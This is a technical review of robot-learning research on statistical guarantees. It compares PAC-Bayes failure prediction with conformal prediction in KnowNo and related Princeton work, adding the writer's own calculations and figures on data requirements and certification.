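In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid, Snyder, Ren and a fourth co-author trained a second network to predict failures from the robot's sensor readings. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* had already used a learned safety function to detect failures, but without a guarantee on how often its warnings would be right.

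Here the PAC-Bayes prior and posterior are distributions over failure predictors, while the robot's policy stays fixed. The policy can come from any training method, because the proof uses only its rollouts. In each environment, the predictor's loss is 1 if it raises an alarm during a run that would have succeeded or raises none before a failure, and 0 otherwise. The whole run still counts as one data point, and the bound has the same form as before.

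For the drone, the predictor processed the four latest depth images 20 times a second. The drone takes about half a second to stop, so a useful warning had to come at least ten images before a collision. The researchers used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior and its bound. For a robot arm choosing among three mugs on a table, they used 5,000 for each. They tested three mug policies of different quality and counted a run as a failure if the gripper hit a mug too hard.

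| Policy | Policy's failure rate | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

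The bounds are fairly tight in simulation, within about 3 percentage points of the observed error rates. On hardware, the middle mug policy's predictor had an error rate of 13.3%, slightly above its bound of 13.0%, but 30 trials are too few to make that difference meaningful.

In the drone flights, the predictor caught all 11 runs that would have ended in a crash, which the researchers confirmed by repeating each stopped flight without it. The predictor can prevent a crash, but it doesn't make the policy any better at reaching its goal. When some obstacles were hidden behind others, the drone stopped in 11 of 15 flights, twice unnecessarily, and completed only four.

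Overall error rates can also be misleading. With the best mug policy, a predictor that never raises an alarm would be wrong only 12.4% of the time, yet it would miss every failure. Farid and colleagues constructed a simple example in which no predictor based on the robot's observations makes fewer errors than one that always predicts success. In that example, one run in eight fails, and the outcome depends partly on something the robot can't observe.

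They therefore derived separate bounds for the false-negative rate, which is the share of failures that the predictor misses, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm. During training, the designer can give more weight to whichever error is worse. In simulation, the observed rates followed these bounds closely for both the drone and the arm.

These bounds weaken rapidly when failures are rare. They limit missed failures as a share of all runs, and that limit must be divided by the failure rate to bound the share of failures that are missed. If a policy failed once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 training environments would produce only about ten failures. By the writer's calculation, the penalty in the published false-negative bound would then exceed 1 even with a KL divergence of zero, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Farid and colleagues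 acknowledged that policies with success rates such as 99.9% might need very large training sets. The most reliable policy in their tests succeeded about 87.5% of the time.

The predictor gives a warning during a single run, but its guarantee is an average. A false-negative bound of 10% would mean that the predictor misses at most a tenth of failures across new environments from the training distribution. The bound would not give the probability that a particular alarm is correct. With the middle mug policy on the real arm, three of the nine alarms were false.

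Farid and colleagues also compared their method with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold that achieves a chosen error rate. Conformal prediction needs less data, since its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/N rather than 1/√N, but its standard guarantee is an average over all the datasets the designer could have collected. In their simple example, conformal predictors met a 5% error target on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. With PAC-Bayes, the designer can make such failures as rare as desired by lowering δ, though this loosens the bound. Ren nevertheless chose conformal prediction in 2023 for KnowNo, a system that lets a robot ask a person for help when it is unsure what to do.

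## From guarantees on a policy to calibrated decisions, 2023 to 2026

A person might ask a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A large language model can turn the request into a plan, but it may confidently choose the metal bowl. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and calculates how confident the model must be before the robot may act without help. The paper won the Best Student Paper Award at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning, according to Ren's website.

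### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The language model proposes four different next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then takes the full list as input and gives each letter a probability. A whole sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, and scoring single letters avoids this problem. The probabilities can still be badly wrong. In the researchers' tests, for example, GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B.

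Conformal prediction corrects for such errors with a calibration set, N held-out scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. Each scenario gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model doubted the right answer. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, the threshold is

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario, every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂ passes. If only one passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

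With 400 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.93 (an invented figure). Any option with a probability of at least 0.07 then passes. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.38, both pass and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.95, only that bowl passes and the robot goes ahead.

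The proof assumes that the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the 400 calibration scenarios. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so it is no higher than the 341st calibration score with probability of at least 341/401, or 85.04%. In that case the right option passes. The proof doesn't depend on the model being good. With a worse model, the threshold is higher, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often.

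In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the scenarios can't be single decisions. Ren and colleagues treated the whole sequence as one data point and scored it by the step at which the model was least confident in the right action. *PAC-Bayes Control* had handled the same problem similarly, by counting a whole rollout as one prediction.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

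The 85% in this example is an average over all possible calibration sets, the weakness that Farid and colleagues had pointed out in 2022. KnowNo uses a stronger version of the guarantee, which holds for the set in hand with probability 1 − δ:

success rate ≥ the δ-quantile of Beta(N + 1 − v, v), with v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

Here ε̂ is a stricter error rate than the user asked for, and the designer lowers it until the right-hand side reaches the target. Ren and colleagues used N = 400 and δ = 0.01.

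The writer calculates that with the 341st score, the true rate would fall below 85% for nearly half of all calibration sets, and below about 81% for one in a hundred. To guarantee a rate of at least 85% with probability 0.99, the designer has to use the 357th score instead, which amounts to aiming for 89%.

This margin of 4 percentage points shrinks roughly as 1/√N, like the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound, so the stronger version loses most of the data advantage that Farid and colleagues credited to conformal prediction. Conformal prediction still gives a tighter limit, however. The 357th score leaves 43 misses among the 400 calibration scenarios, for which conformal prediction gives a limit of 15%. A PAC-Bayes bound for the same misses, with a KL divergence of zero, would give about 18%.

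### Results with real robots

In simulation, a robot arm had to move blocks and bowls, following instructions with vague phrases such as "a few blocks". KnowNo came closer to its 85% target than the other methods across three kinds of ambiguity, with 200 trials of each.

The researchers tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which uses the model's probabilities as they are and adds options until their probabilities sum to a target. They tuned Simple Set in simulation to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo, so the main comparison is how much help each method needed.

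| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo reached the same quality of plan while asking for help less often, but it still needed help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. A robot that always asked would also meet the target, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of the robot's competence. When the researchers replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, 87% of plans were still right, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of scenarios. They did not run that version on the real robot.

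The mobile robot completed only 76% of its tasks, against a target of 85%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. The theorem also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers faithfully. Ren and colleagues name all three assumptions as limitations. The 2020 guarantee accounted for failures of perception and movement, at least in simulation, because it was based on scores for complete rollouts.

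*LBAP* (2024), a later method for the same problem, uses KnowNo as a basic baseline and adds a measure of whether an action is feasible.

### The two guarantees compared

| | PAC-Bayes (2020 mug policy) | Conformal prediction (KnowNo) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new cases | Same distribution as the training environments | Same distribution as the calibration scenarios |
| Further assumptions | The simulator matches the real task, if the bound is to apply there | The person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step |
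| What the guarantee limits | Average cost of a complete rollout | How often the right action is missing from the set |
| What the designer trains | A distribution over policies, against the bound | Nothing; the calibration set only fixes a threshold |
| What the designer needs beforehand | A good prior | Any confidence score, though a poor one means more questions |
| What the robot does in a hard case | Acts, and may fail | Asks a person, if the model's probabilities reveal the difficulty |

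The last row shows the biggest practical difference. A PAC-Bayes policy with a guaranteed success rate of 93% cannot decline the other 7% of mugs. KnowNo can pass some hard cases to a person, much as the 2022 failure predictor could stop a drone. But if the model is confident and wrong, only the wrong option passes the threshold, and the robot carries it out.

Both guarantees are also averages, and KnowNo's average includes the cases in which a person helped. The guarantee doesn't separately limit the error rate when the robot acts alone. In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted alone in 33% of trials. If all the errors occurred in those trials, about four in ten of its unassisted choices were wrong.

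Neither method protects against distribution shift, so a threshold calibrated in an office kitchen guarantees nothing in a workshop.

### Why the group changed methods

Project slides by Majumdar (2022) present generalization theory as the key technical idea, with PAC-Bayes as the example. In the abstract of an October 2023 talk at Stanford, *Robots that know when they don't know*, Majumdar named conformal prediction alongside generalization theory and said that the group wanted methods that improve as foundation models do, meaning large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The abstract for Majumdar's later talk of the same title at Carnegie Mellon University has almost the same wording.

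*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), which Ren and Majumdar co-wrote, contains the clearest published criticism of the older approach. It lists *PAC-Bayes Control* and two of the group's later papers among methods that "require end-to-end training and a good prior". *Robots That Ask For Help* likewise presents it as an advantage that KnowNo works without fine-tuning the language model.

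In Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?*, Ren said that the robot should ask for only as much help as it needs to reach the success rate its user wants. The user therefore chooses the success rate, which in the PAC-Bayes work was a result of training.

These sources contain no statement that the group gave up PAC-Bayes because it had failed. The writer infers that two things made the change attractive. Retraining a large language model against a bound would have been expensive, and the designer might not have had access to its weights. A robot that can ask for help can also succeed more often than its model could alone.

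A very high target success rate would still need much more data than KnowNo used. Princeton Engineering gives the example of a surgical robot, whose user would tolerate few errors. With 400 calibration scenarios, the highest success rate that conformal prediction can guarantee with probability 0.99 is about 98.9%, and the threshold is then the worst score in the set. Guaranteeing 99.9% takes at least 4,603 scenarios. The researchers reported that labelling 400 scenarios for single-step tasks took an hour and a half, so 4,603 would take about 17 hours at that speed. That is a modest amount of work, but with such a strict threshold the robot might ask for help almost every time.

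### Obstacles and open questions

Dixit and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a robot that had no person to ask for help. Their four-legged robot used a pretrained network to draw boxes around the chairs in a room, and a planner steered it around the boxes. The boxes sometimes missed part of a chair, so the researchers enlarged every box by a fixed margin, chosen so that the boxes would cover all the obstacles in at least 85% of new rooms.

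If the designer calibrates the margin on views from the robot's usual routes, the larger boxes change those routes, and the robot then sees the chairs from angles that were not in the calibration data. Dixit and colleagues avoided this by scoring each calibration room by its worst view. The score is the smallest margin that covers every obstacle from all of a fixed set of sampled positions, so it does not depend on the robot's route. The guarantee then holds with any planner that keeps the robot out of the boxes, provided the obstacles stand still.

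For the 85% target, the margin was 0.73 metres. Averaging over views would have given 0.02 metres because most views are easy, but one bad view can cause a collision. A 0.73-metre margin could block many routes, so the robot treats space as blocked only if every view so far has marked it as possibly occupied. The blocked area shrinks quickly as the robot moves.

The method had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, though the robot reached its goal slightly less often than with the other methods. In 30 arrangements of real chairs, it was safe in 90% of trials, while the version that averaged over views hit a chair in half of them. As with the group's earlier trials, these results are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the bound holds on hardware, since 27 safe runs in 30 are compatible with a true safety rate as low as about 74%. There is much stronger evidence that the method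 is safer than the averaging version.

Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction in *Explore until Confident* to decide when a robot should stop exploring. The robot moves through an unfamiliar home to answer a multiple-choice question, such as whether the dishwasher is open. Each time it pauses, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, scores the possible answers, and the robot discards any that score below the threshold set by conformal prediction. It stops exploring when one answer is left.

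The researchers calibrated the threshold on 300 questions and tested it on 200. The robot used about 71% of the permitted steps to answer 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% when it stopped according to the model's uncalibrated rating of how useful the view was. In tests on a real robot, it answered four of six questions correctly with either method, and took fewer steps with the calibrated one in two cases.

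These success rates are low because the model often misread a scene even when the right object was in view, which calibration can't correct. If several answers remain when time runs out, the robot gives its best guess, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The paper also says that a robot that stops with one answer can be confident in it at the chosen level, but this overstates the theorem for the same reason as in KnowNo. With a 15% error limit, if half of the runs end with a single answer, up to 30% of those answers could be wrong.

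### Certifying a policy with fresh trials

The 2020 work was about a different question, how often a given policy will succeed in a new environment. A designer can answer this much more simply than with PAC-Bayes by fixing the policy after training, running it in environments not used in training, and calculating the highest failure rate compatible with the results.

The 500 test environments in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* already provide the data for this. The mug policy failed in eight of them, which at 99% confidence certifies a success rate of about 96.5%, compared with 93.0% from the PAC-Bayes bound. (This and the following calculations are the writer's own, and they treat the trials as independent.)

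The higher figure requires another 500 environments, but adding them to the PAC-Bayes training set would have helped less. With 1,000 training environments and the same failure rate, the bound would have guaranteed about 94.7%. Fresh trials are the better way to certify a finished policy in a simulated task, where new environments are easy to generate.

They can also certify the real robot without a simulator. The 74 successes in 75 real grasps would support a success rate of about 91.5% if each trial had used a different mug.

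PAC-Bayes has the advantage that its bound holds for every posterior at once, so training can search for the posterior with the lowest bound. A fresh trial certifies only a policy that the designer chose beforehand. If the designer tests 50 policies on the same environments and reports the best, the calculation has to account for the chance that any of them did well by luck. The standard correction adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to the confidence term. That amount is also the largest possible KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound with a uniform prior over 50 policies.

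Certifying 99.9% reliability takes 4,603 trials without a failure, or about 6,600 with one. A PAC-Bayes guarantee at that level would need roughly 14,000 training environments, also without a failure. At one minute per trial, 4,603 grasps would take a real arm 77 hours, and any change to the policy would require a new set of trials. The 2026 benchmark RoboLab recommends 100 trials per task, which could certify at most 95.5% reliability even if every trial succeeded.

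PAC-Bayes research on robot learning has continued, but the 2026 bound from Yeganegi and colleagues limits a prediction error rather than the failure rate.

### Ren's work at Physical Intelligence

Ren now works at Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots and lists him on its team. *ActionCodec2* (2026) lists Ren as a co-author in its citation for π0.5, the company's 2025 vision-language-action model. This kind of model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements.

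The company measures generalization by testing its models in places and on tasks that were not in the training data. In its announcement of π0.5, Physical Intelligence criticized earlier evaluations, including those of its own previous model, for using environments that closely matched training. It had π0.5 clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to the model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports results on tasks that never appeared in training. One robot folded laundry although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. The company calls these results the first signs that a model can recombine skills it learned on different tasks.

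The company therefore tests its models on cases that break the assumption behind the PAC-Bayes proofs. The results cover a much wider range of situations than resized mugs in a simulator, but they are experimental evidence and don't give an upper bound on how often a robot will fail in a new home.
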